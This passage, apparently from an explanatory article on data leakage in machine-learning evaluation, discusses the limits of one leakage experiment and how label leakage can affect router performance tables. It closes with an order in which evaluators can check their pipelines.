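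Sharma also chose how strong to make each leak, so the order of the top three isn't a general rule. The duplicates covered only 20 percent of the test items, and copying all of them would presumably have had a larger effect. The target encoding used a random category unrelated to the labels, and the feature selection had at least 150 columns of random noise to choose from. All the datasets were small tables with two possible outcomes, and none of the classifiers was a language model.

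The distinction between leaks that involve test labels and leaks that don't is more likely to carry over, and it applies to routers. A table of which model does best on each type of question works much like target encoding. If an evaluator builds it from all the questions, including the test set, and some types have only two or three questions, the table will partly contain the test answers.

An evaluator with limited time should start with anything that lets the system read the answer, then check every step that uses labels, and then look for test items that also appear in the calibration or training data. Scaling and similar steps can come last, and they are also the easiest to fix, since splitting the data first takes almost no extra work.
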